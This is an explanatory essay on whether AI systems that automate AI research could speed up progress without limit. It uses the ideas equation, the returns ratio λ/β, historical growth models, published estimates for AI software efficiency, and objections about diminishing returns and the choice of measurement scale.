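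Kremer's simple model also has trouble with the recent history of technology. It makes technological progress proportional to population, and population doubled between 1950 and the late 1980s. The growth rate of productivity should have doubled too, but it stayed level or declined. The economist Charles Jones proposed a more general rule that avoids this problem. It is the ideas equation, and most later models of AI research use some version of it:

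dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the rate at which technology improves. On the right, δ is a constant that sets the overall pace, and L is the amount of research labour. In a model of ancient history L can be the whole population, but in a modern economy it means the people who do research.

The exponent λ measures how much more a larger research effort achieves. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year. It can be below 1 because some researchers duplicate one another's work, and it could be above 1 if they learn enough from one another.

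The exponent β measures how quickly further ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, as Kremer's simple model assumes, a fixed group of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, A drops out of the right side, and the group adds the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage. If β is between 0 and 1, earlier discoveries help researchers, but not enough to keep the percentage from falling. If β is above 1, even the absolute amount falls, as if the easy discoveries had been used up.

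Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δL^λ / A^β

Suppose that β is above 0. As technology improves, the bottom of the fraction gets larger, so growth slows unless the top gets larger at the same pace. The top grows λ times as fast as research labour and the bottom grows β times as fast as technology. For steady growth these have to be equal, and so

growth rate of technology = (λ/β) × growth rate of research labour

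With a constant number of researchers, technology would keep improving, but its percentage growth rate would fall towards zero. For example, if λ and β are both 1 and the number of researchers doubles every 20 years, technology also doubles every 20 years. If the number of researchers then stops growing, the next three doublings of technology take 29, 58 and 115 years.

The returns ratio, λ/β, also explains how population growth could speed up for so long even if ideas were getting harder to find. In the Malthusian world, a 1 percent improvement in technology led to about 3 percent more people, each of them a potential inventor, so growth accelerated as long as the returns ratio was above one third. Kremer roughly estimated λ at 1.2 and β at 0.6, a returns ratio of 2, by combining the long record of population with modern growth rates of 2 percent for productivity and 1 percent for population.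 These values depend on round numbers and on the assumption that one equation covers all of history, so I would not put much weight on them.

Once higher output stopped producing more people, research labour had to grow for other reasons. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while income per person kept rising by about 1.7 percent a year. Roodman takes this as a reason to doubt that population growth explains steady economic growth. Jones's equation is consistent with these figures if a rising share of people went into research, or if Americans used more ideas from abroad. But the share of people doing research can't rise forever, so on this account the steady growth of the past two centuries is temporary unless something else adds researchers.

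### How good is the record of acceleration?

Population growth has slowed since 1968, but world economic output doubled between 2000 and 2019, far faster than it grew in the Middle Ages. Some researchers therefore look for the hyperbolic pattern in output instead of population.

The most careful attempt, Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), fits a growth model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. Roodman finds that the growth rate rises with output to the power 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half. This feedback is weaker than in the 1960 curve but still strong enough to produce a mathematical singularity, with a median date of 2047. Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, notes that the model gives a 50 percent probability of growth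 of at least 30 percent a year by 2043, while standard extrapolations give about 3 percent or less.

Most of the historical data fall near the middle of the range the model predicts, but growth was faster than predicted in the nineteenth century and has been slower since 1960. With data ending in 2000, the median date for the singularity was 2031, and nineteen more years of data moved it sixteen years later. The same model applied to population gives 2175. The fall in births can enter the model only as a run of unfavourable chance events within an unchanged process, so it delays the predicted explosion but does not remove it.

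Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, though he doesn't expect output to become infinite. He shows that this instability can lead to collapse as well as explosive growth. In one simulation, he added slowly renewing natural resources that economic activity uses up. Output grew faster and faster until the resources ran out, then fell to zero.

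Tom Davidson's report for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, also describes growth over the past 10,000 years as super-exponential. But it acknowledges that income per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Davidson's case for faster growth depends on AI restoring the missing link rather than on the recent trend continuing.

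In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel doubts that the old trend existed. He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an earlier book. He accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a feedback loop that had been building for millennia.

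The early evidence for accelerating growth in Kremer's table is fragile. The table lists 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth rose from 0.037 percent a year before AD 1 to 0.061 percent after it. But if the true figure for AD 1 was 50 percent higher, which is quite possible given how uncertain ancient population estimates are, growth instead fell from 0.042 to 0.034 percent a year.

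The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of this in the discussion below Garfinkel's essay, but he argued that removing bad data makes us more uncertain but doesn't favour a one-off transition. The data after 1500 are better and do show acceleration. Roodman added that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth is proportional to output. A much weaker relation would also produce a singularity.

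The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) instead describes history as a series of eras, each with a constant growth rate. In one version, output doubled about every 230,000 years among hunters and every 860 years among farmers, and it doubles every 15 years in the industrial era. A brief intermediate phase smooths the change from farming to industry. The average error is 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But we would expect Hanson's curve to fit more closely, because it has eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has three.

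Hanson's preferred version drops the intermediate phase and makes the change from farming to industry very gradual, but it implies growth of about 5.5 percent a year by 2020, well above the actual rate. It also doesn't rule out another acceleration. If growth speeds up as much in the next era as it did in the last ones, output would double every couple of weeks. Roodman points out that a continuing series of such jumps, each coming sooner than the last, would still end in a singularity.

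The early population data are too poor to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps. But the failure of the 1960 forecast doesn't depend on those data, because growth slowed during the best-measured part of the record.

### Which mistake the 1960 forecast made

Von Foerster and his coauthors assumed that a larger population grows at a faster rate, which may well have been right for most of the record. But they held the strength of that feedback fixed, so their forecast was static in one respect. It did not allow for changes in how many children people would have as they became richer.

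A better fit to the same data could not have revealed the problem, because world population totals contain no information about why parents have children. The evidence was in national trends, since births had fallen in France during the nineteenth century and in much of Europe before the Second World War. The 1960 paper used world totals partly to reduce the influence of local fluctuations, but this also hid the countries where higher incomes no longer led to more births.

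The forecast is still true as a conditional statement. If population had kept growing as it had before, it would have approached infinity around now, but growth did not continue that way. An intelligence explosion also depends on a condition, which is that better AI keeps producing more effective research. Falling birth rates are no evidence against that, since the number of AI researchers doesn't depend on human births. But a forecaster still has to show that each step from better AI to more effective research, and back to better AI, will keep working as the process speeds up.

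## What changes when AI systems are the researchers

The population loop broke because richer parents had fewer children, so new ideas no longer led to more people who could have ideas. AI could restart the loop, because once an AI system can do research, better software lets the same computers do more of it. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) summarizes Davidson's argument that AI systems could take the place of people in the loop.

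### The ideas equation with AI labour

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example. One AI researcher takes up a whole computer and writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the computer can run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18. The three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows even though the research staff keeps growing. But if the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if that pattern continues, all later doublings happen within 8 months of the start. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but the difficulty grows faster than the staff only in the first.

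The ideas equation makes this general:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is now the level of AI software and L is the amount of research labour. As before, λ measures how much a larger research effort achieves, and β how fast further ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour depends on the computing power that runs them and on how much research each unit of computing power can do:

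L = C × A

C is the computing power that runs AI researchers, and A measures efficiency. If A doubles, the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers. Substituting for L gives

dA/dt = δ(C × A)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δC^λ A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, only A changes on the right-hand side. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. In the equation dA/dt = kAⁿ, handing the research to AI raises n from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β.

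The condition λ > β, which is the same as a returns ratio λ/β above 1, can hold even when ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β because further progress gets harder, but it also multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ because it doubles the research labour.

The table shows two cases, both with λ = 0.6 and a first doubling that takes one year. For comparison, it includes a human research staff that starts at the same pace and never grows. All figures are in years.

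| | β = 0.4, fixed human staff | β = 0.4, AI researchers | β = 0.8, fixed human staff | β = 0.8, AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1.32 | 0.87 | 1.74 | 1.15 |
| Third | 1.74 | 0.76 | 3.03 | 1.32 |
| Tenth | 12.1 | 0.29 | 147 | 3.5 |
| Total for ten doublings | 47 | 5.8 | 344 | 20 |

When β is 0.4, each doubling by AI researchers takes about 13 percent less time than the last, and the model reaches infinity after about 7.7 years. This happens because keeping a steady pace would take 59 percent more research labour for each doubling of the software, and the doubling supplies 100 percent more. When β is 0.8, a steady pace would take 152 percent more labour, which is more than the doubling supplies. Each doubling then takes about 15 percent longer than the last, and the model never reaches infinity. Although the feedback is too weak to cause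 acceleration, the AI researchers still improve the software a thousandfold in 20 years, which would take the human staff 344 years.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) derive the same condition in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* In their example, which uses published estimates of λ and β, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. They get the same result for software improvements that make AI systems more capable instead of cheaper to run, if research labour rises in proportion to those improvements. They call this assumption potentially questionable.

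Whether progress accelerates depends on every link in the loop. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) multiply the strengths of the links to get the strength of the whole loop. In L = C × A, a 1 percent improvement in software adds 1 percent to research labour. If it added only half a percent, the condition for acceleration would be λ/2 > β, and progress would slow down even with β at 0.4. Full automation closes the loop, but progress accelerates only if the links are strong enough, so Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines can design better machines.

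### A larger workforce is not yet an acceleration

Discussions of automated research often start from how many AI researchers there would be. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, per day. In one benchmark, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with an eight-hour limit. If 500,000 tokens equal one researcher's working day, the company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, it could run 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ.

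This assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers will need no more computation than today's. Forethought warns that the first ones might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of them would then do only as much work as a few thousand people, though they would need less computation as the software improved.

A sudden increase in the workforce speeds up research once. Whether research then keeps speeding up depends on λ and β. With λ = 0.6, a thousandfold increase in research labour makes progress about 63 times as fast. If β is 0.8, the growth rate then falls by 13 percent with each doubling of the software. Progress would return to the pace set by human researchers after about thirty doublings, a billionfold improvement.

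Such a large number is a reason to doubt that λ stays the same for a workforce a thousand times larger. Even so, a loop that slows down could start very fast. In one of Forethought's examples, the software doubles in the first month and each further doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last. The software still improves about thirtyfold within a year.

### How AI researchers differ from people

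Kremer's loop depended on how fast people can multiply, how much food the land provides, and what parents do when they get richer. AI systems that do research differ in all three respects, and most of the differences strengthen the loop.

Copying an AI researcher is much faster than raising a human one. Births could not keep up once technology improved too fast, but a company can start another copy of an AI system as soon as it has the chips to run it. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) notes that new copies can begin with the same knowledge as the old ones, without years of education. According to Chan and colleagues, the current pace of efficiency gains would make a fully automated workforce a hundred times larger within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to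 grow that much. Copying strengthens the loop by removing the biological limit on how fast labour can grow, although developing each new system still takes time.

Improvements also reach the whole AI workforce at once. When a company develops a better version of its AI system, it can replace every copy. L = C × A relies on this, since A multiplies all of C, not just the newest part. People can share an idea, but each of them has to learn it, and a gifted scientist can't pass the gift on to colleagues. Better training for human researchers mostly benefits those who have yet to be trained. This difference between AI and human researchers also strengthens the loop.

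The most important difference may be who decides how many researchers there are, because that is where the old loop failed. Unlike parents, the owners of computers have no reason to want fewer AI researchers as they grow richer. They gain from running another one as long as it earns more than its chips and electricity cost, and higher profits let them buy more chips. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* applies a similar condition to the whole economy, where growth is explosive if each dollar spent on running AI models eventually returns more than a dollar in output. Higher income would then add researchers instead of reducing births, which strengthens the loop. But the link still depends on people's choices. A company might earn more by using its chips to serve customers than by using them for research, or a government might limit what the company can do.

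In the AI loop, chips and electricity replace land and food. With a fixed number of chips, a 1 percent improvement in software supports 1 percent more AI researchers. In Kremer's model the figure was about 3 percent more people, so a returns ratio above one third was enough for acceleration. The AI loop needs a ratio above 1. A measures something different in each model, so the higher threshold doesn't by itself make the AI loop weaker. For the same reason, we can't use a returns ratio estimated for the whole economy to judge whether the ratio for AI software is above 1.

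The limited supply of chips weakens the loop in the short run, much as the limited supply of land did, especially since AI researchers and their experiments need the same chips. In the longer run, the supply of chips could strengthen the loop, because factories can make more of them, while the supply of land is hard to expand.

Copies of one AI system share the same biases, so they will tend to try the same approaches and overlook the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred copies of Einstein might have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with one Niels Bohr. Such duplication lowers λ in the ideas equation, which weakens the loop. In the accelerating case above, a fall in λ from 0.6 to 0.4 would end the acceleration. A value of λ estimated from human researchers, who differ in training and temperament, could therefore be too high for AI. Trammell expects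 this weakness to be temporary, because neural networks are easier to alter than brains, so developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

### How many researchers can work at once

Any λ above zero, however low, implies that a large enough research staff could make progress arbitrarily fast, which is implausible. In Trammell's example of a robot factory, no number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to test some changes before they can design the next ones. A good simulator would let them test more changes in parallel, but someone has to build it first.

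Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. They set a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time, and research can raise that limit. AI researchers can share code and complete records of their experiments, so the limit would probably jump when they took over from people. Progress after the jump depends on how fast the limit keeps rising. If it keeps up with research labour, λ > β is still the right condition. If it rises more slowly than research labour but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

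Hardly anyone has studied which of these is most likely. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. The results would show at what group size additional agents start to repeat the others' work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

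The equation also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. If Tadepalli is right, a million copies of a mediocre AI researcher may contribute less than L = C × A suggests, but making each copy more capable could contribute more.

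*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that when A measures efficiency, the equation describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of researchers grows but their intelligence stays the same. The paper treats this as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. That seems reasonable for AI systems that already match the best human researchers, but we can't infer much from it about weaker ones.

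### Research that is only partly automated

The derivation assumes that AI does all the research. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them. But people still do some of the work, and that weakens the loop more than you might expect from their share of the work.

Suppose a research project takes ten days. AI does nine days of the work and people do one, and the steps must be done in sequence. Doubling the AI's efficiency cuts the project to 5.5 days. A second doubling cuts it to 3.25 days and a third to about 2.1, but no number of doublings can cut it to less than one day. The first doubling makes research 82 percent faster, the second 69 percent and the third 53 percent.

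In the case with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, research has to speed up by 59 percent with each doubling of software quality to keep growth steady. At first it speeds up by more than that, so growth accelerates until the software is about 4.5 times as good as at the start. By then people's work takes up a third of each project, and growth begins to slow. In the long run, growth behaves as it would with a fixed human staff. If people did only 1 percent of the work at the start instead of 10 percent, the slowdown would begin after an improvement of about fifty times. Automating more of the work delays the slowdown, but it still comes if the amount of work left to people stays fixed.

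AI systems might also learn to do more of the tasks as they improve, so that people's part keeps shrinking. Growth can then keep accelerating even if people always do some of the work. For that to happen in the ten-day project, people's part would have to shrink by more than 37 percent with each doubling of the software.

Tadepalli models this in detail and concludes that both efficiency and capability have to improve fast enough. Efficiency is how much research a chip can do on the tasks AI has already learned, and capability is the share of tasks AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold up the research, as in the example. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour does not grow. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth for AI researchers, and without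 them the loop lacks the link that the human population loop lost.

The remaining human tasks slow research less if extra work on other tasks can make up for them. In the ten-day project it can't, so the human tasks limit research to ten times its original speed. Tadepalli's main calibration assumes that it partly can. When AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit is then about 370 times what the human staff could achieve alone, and the share left to people has to shrink by only about a sixth with each doubling. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The disagreement is therefore more about the pace of automation than about whether AI can ever do the last task, which could be a difficult one, such as choosing which problems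 are worth working on.

A similar limit can exist in the software. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improvements that it can check quickly, such as making an existing program run faster, than at designing new kinds of neural network. Suppose the computation needed to run an AI system is the sum of what two processes use, and AI improves only one of them. The total falls a lot at first, but soon the other process accounts for nearly all of it, and further improvements hardly matter. Some components are also close to their limits. A program that uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", and while it lasted, it could look just like the start of an intelligence explosion.

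### What the equation still holds fixed

Replacing L with C × A makes the forecast dynamic in one respect, because the amount of research labour now depends on the software. Several other parts of the forecast are still static.

The most obvious is C, which covers both the number of chips and the share of them that runs AI researchers. Holding it fixed leaves out ways AI could increase its own computing power. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a probability of about 50 percent that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress on its own, about 65 percent for a loop through better chip technology, and about 80 percent for one through the production of more chips. These are judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that a fixed C makes the forecast underestimate the chance that growth accelerates. Davidson and colleagues include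 research in other sectors and let higher output fund more research. Their model reaches a mathematical singularity within six years in a simulation that automates all software research but only 5 percent of other sectors.

Other assumptions make the forecast growth too fast. In the equation, better software raises the growth rate with no delay for training or testing a new system. The equation also leaves out possible shortages of training data and possible decisions by governments or companies to slow down.

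A is also a single number, although AI systems can improve at some things much faster than at others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop depends only on the narrow ones, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI made much slower progress in work where results are hard to check. A forecaster could therefore be right about the loop and still be wrong about its effects on the economy.

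Finally, λ and β are constants in the equation, but the process it describes would probably change them. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested such models on technologies that improve by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would be much faster. The returns ratio must also fall below 1 at some point, because there is a limit to what software can do on a given set of chips. Forethought sees no reason to expect this limit to be just above human level. People are merely the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and AI systems that match them will probably have used far more computation in training than a brain uses while growing up, which leaves a lot of room for greater efficiency. This is a reason to expect substantial progress before the limit, but it doesn't establish how long λ would stay above β.

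## Whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds researchers

When AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates only if the returns ratio, λ/β, is above 1. Nobody has run such a feedback loop, so estimates of the ratio come from data on human researchers, whose numbers grew for other reasons. Economists have long measured how much more research each advance takes than the last, and several groups have recently applied the same methods to AI software.

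### How much harder ideas have become

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) studies research productivity, the progress that a given research effort produces, with computer chips as one of its main examples. Thorstad reports that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that Moore's law continued only because the industry put far more labour and money into research. Thorstad sees the same pattern in medicine and agriculture. A billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Developed countries spent over 60 percent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet crop yields grew more slowly.

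These cases are good evidence that β is above 0, but acceleration depends on whether β is below λ. The chip figures suggest it is. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings, which gives a returns ratio of about 5. Forethought cites similar estimates by Davidson, of about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, and warns that they may be somewhat high. A field's returns ratio can therefore be far above 1 even while its ideas get much harder to find.

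### Estimating the ratio for AI software

Under steady growth, technology grows λ/β times as fast as research labour. Turning this around gives the usual way to estimate the ratio:

returns ratio = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

The method gives the ratio but not λ or β separately. Tadepalli gives a recent example. It uses continuous growth rates, so 0.69 a year means one doubling a year.

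The top of the fraction is the rate at which AI systems need less computing power to reach a fixed level of performance. Tadepalli focuses on the computing power needed to run a system, rather than train it, because this determines how many AI researchers a chip can support. The most direct measurement tracks the price of reaching a given score on a set of graduate-level science questions with open models, which anyone can download. With the effect of better hardware removed, the rate is 1.17 a year. But this measurement covers few models over less than two years, so Tadepalli gives it half the weight and divides the other half equally among three longer records of training efficiency. The last column of the table shows the returns ratio that each measurement would give by itself.

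| What the measurement covers | Growth rate per year | Time to double efficiency | Returns ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running open language models | 1.17 | 7 months | 1.36 |
| Training language models | 0.99 | 8 months | 1.15 |
| Training image-recognition models | 0.92 | 9 months | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | about 8 years | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | 0.92 | 9 months | 1.07 |

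Tadepalli's denominator is the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies since late 2022, 0.86 a year, or one doubling every 9.7 months. The ratio is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, so each doubling of research effort has come with slightly more than one doubling of efficiency.

The low figure in the fourth row comes from a study that retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. The rest came from changes that help more when a model uses more computing power. Forecasts that hold the number of chips fixed may therefore overstate future gains, because the same innovations would have improved efficiency much less if models had stayed small.

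The ratio depends just as much on how research effort is measured. Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grew by only about 23 percent a year. If the relevant ideas came from the whole sector, the ratio would be above 4. If computing power for experiments counts as part of the research effort, the ratio falls to 0.8. Tadepalli writes that Davidson and colleagues report staff growth of about 140 percent a year at AI companies, but that the calibration of their own model implies 110 percent for software researchers. With Tadepalli's figure for efficiency, those rates give ratios of 1.05 and 1.24 respectively. Davidson and colleagues' forecast depends less on this ratio because their model includes other feedbacks.

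### Estimates from different fields

Forethought collected estimates for several kinds of software. Most came from the research group Epoch AI, which measured research effort by the number of researchers in a field. The table also includes an estimate for language models by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill and a range for chess, both from Tadepalli's comparison of published figures.

| Field | Returns ratio | Range |
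|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under simple constraints) | 1.1 | |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Satisfiability solvers (finding whether a logical formula can be true) | 3.5 | |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | |

The last figure is the ratio of two annual growth rates. The median family of algorithms became 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems. Between 1970 and 2014, US programming employment grew about 12-fold and bachelor's degrees in computer science about 25-fold, or roughly 7 percent a year, and 28 divided by 7 is 4. Forethought advises treating this figure with particular caution. Close to half of the algorithm families hardly improved, so the median's ratio of 4 is a poor guide to any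 particular family.

Most central estimates are above 1, but the ranges for chess and image recognition include 1. The image-recognition estimate also measures the cost of training, which doesn't directly determine how many AI researchers a company can run.

Forethought then adjusts the ratio. Fine-tuning, better prompting and faster ways of running a model multiply the gains from better training, which could raise the ratio by up to a factor of two. New abilities, which efficiency figures partly miss, could plausibly double it again. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. But researchers made the past gains while their computing power was growing, and may have been picking the easiest improvements at each new scale of hardware. With fixed chips there would be no new scale, so Forethought lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2. These adjustments are judgements, and they change the estimate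 as much as most of the differences between fields do.

The next table assumes that the first doubling of software efficiency takes one month and that λ is 1, which means AI researchers never duplicate one another's work. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand.

| Returns ratio | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.33 times | 300 years |
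| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 months |
| 0.93 | 1.05 times | 13 months |
| 1.07 | 0.96 times | 8 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times | 5 months |
| 2.52 | 0.66 times | 3 months |

The lowest and highest ratios in the table are the ends of Tadepalli's 95 percent interval, so the evidence is compatible with a thousandfold improvement taking anywhere from three months to three centuries. When the ratio is close to 1, which side of 1 it falls on makes little difference at first. A loop with a ratio of 0.93 never accelerates, but it reaches a thousandfold improvement only five months later than a loop with a ratio of 1.07. A λ below 1 would reduce the differences between all the rows.

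### Do diminishing returns stop the loop?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. Bringing in a better angler does not change which fish are left. He argues that AI researchers will face diminishing returns too, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

Ideas probably do get harder to find, but the ideas equation already includes this as β, and a loop can still accelerate. Someone who accepts a returns ratio of 1.4 and then lowers the forecast because ideas get harder to find has counted the difficulty twice.

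Thorstad recognises that many models of an intelligence explosion include diminishing returns, but argues that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. The AI research workforce also compounds. In Forethought's accelerating loop, each doubling of efficiency takes 50 percent more papers than the last. After ten doublings, the next one takes 58 times as many papers as the first, but there are 1,024 times as many AI researchers to write them. Compounding widens the lead of whichever effect is stronger, so it supports Thorstad's argument only if the returns ratio is below 1 or later falls below it.

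### Chess ratings and the choice of measure

The computer scientist Edward Felten raised a different objection in a 2018 blog post for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University. The best chess programs improved for more than thirty years while computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms both grew exponentially. Yet their Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in a nearly straight line. Felten asks whether designing machines could be like this. If a machine's skill as a designer rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, and intelligence improves in proportion to that skill, then

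dA/dt = log A

and intelligence grows barely faster than a straight line. Felten finds diminishing returns of this kind very plausible, though he doesn't claim to know that machine design has them.

Felten's equation combines the logarithm from chess with an assumption about difficulty. It implies that a designer of constant skill adds the same absolute amount to A every year, which corresponds to β = 1 in the ideas equation. If the designer added the same percentage instead, β would be 0 and the equation would become dA/dt = A log A, which gives super-exponential growth. But β = 0 contradicts the evidence that ideas get harder to find. For any β above 0, the percentage growth rate in Felten's loop is log A divided by A^β, which eventually falls towards zero. So if research labour increased only with the logarithm of software quality, Felten would be right that there is no explosion.

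The analogy is weakest here because a chess program with twice the computing power can look a little further ahead in a single game, while a company whose chips can do twice as much research can run twice as many projects at once. λ measures how much that helps. It will be low if the projects heavily duplicate each other's work, but that depends on how research teams work, and chess ratings are poor evidence of it. The estimated ratio of 0.8 for chess software, at which a loop would slow down, is better evidence because it compares gains in efficiency with the effort that produced them.

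Thorstad extends the point beyond chess by citing a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Thorstad also notes that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he thinks many readers will find implausible. He concludes that exponential growth in intelligence would require even faster growth in computing power.

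However, whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. A player rated 100 Elo points above another should win about 64 percent of their games, or odds of 1.8 to 1. The odds rise to 3.2 to 1 with a lead of 200 points, 10 to 1 with 400, and 100 to 1 with 800. Elo is thus a logarithmic scale of the odds of winning. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses this to show that the same record of chess progress is linear in Elo and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one.

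Thorstad challenges his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially. A well-known candidate now is the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days. But the logarithm of the time horizon has risen linearly, so a sceptic could turn this exponential trend into a linear one as easily as an optimist can turn the linear trend in chess into an exponential one. The shape of the curve settles very little until someone explains why the chosen scale is the one that matters for research.

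Some conclusions survive a change of scale. Suppose that A is one measure of intelligence and B is its logarithm. When A grows exponentially, B grows linearly, so whether growth is exponential or super-exponential may depend on the measure. But if A goes to infinity at some date, B goes to infinity at the same date, because the logarithm of a quantity grows without limit whenever the quantity does. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls two measures similar if neither can grow without limit unless the other does. If one of two similar measures has a mathematical singularity, the other has one at the same date.

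Dissimilar measures can disagree about whether progress becomes infinite. An AI system that stops making mistakes has an infinite average time between failures, but its percentage of correct answers only reaches 100. Similarly, a METR time horizon could become infinite if a system could do every task of the kind in the test with perfect reliability, however long the task. The system might still learn more slowly than a person or lack creativity. One such measure could therefore have a mathematical singularity without intelligence becoming unlimited.

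The returns ratio's threshold of 1 also depends on the scale, because it comes from L = C × A, where A must measure how much research a chip can do. On a scale that quadrupled whenever research per chip doubled, the estimated ratio and its threshold would both be twice as high. With the right scale, the loop requires only that the same chips do more research, not that computers have become 33 million times more intelligent. But Thorstad is arguing against the claim that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and a larger number of equally intelligent researchers would not by itself make that true. His argument about performance is therefore stronger against claims about where the loop leads than against the loop itself.

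### Efficiency and capability

Research per chip is still a crude measure if there are tasks that AI cannot do at all. Tadepalli's requirement that efficiency and capability both improve fast enough turns the single condition λ > β into a pair:

λη > β

λμ > (1 − σ)β

The top line is about efficiency. When A rises by 1 percent, a chip can do η percent more research on automated tasks. The bottom line is about capability, and there the same rise shrinks by μ percent the share of research tasks that only people can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra work on some tasks can make up for too little on others. In this model it lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more slowly the human share can shrink without holding up the research.

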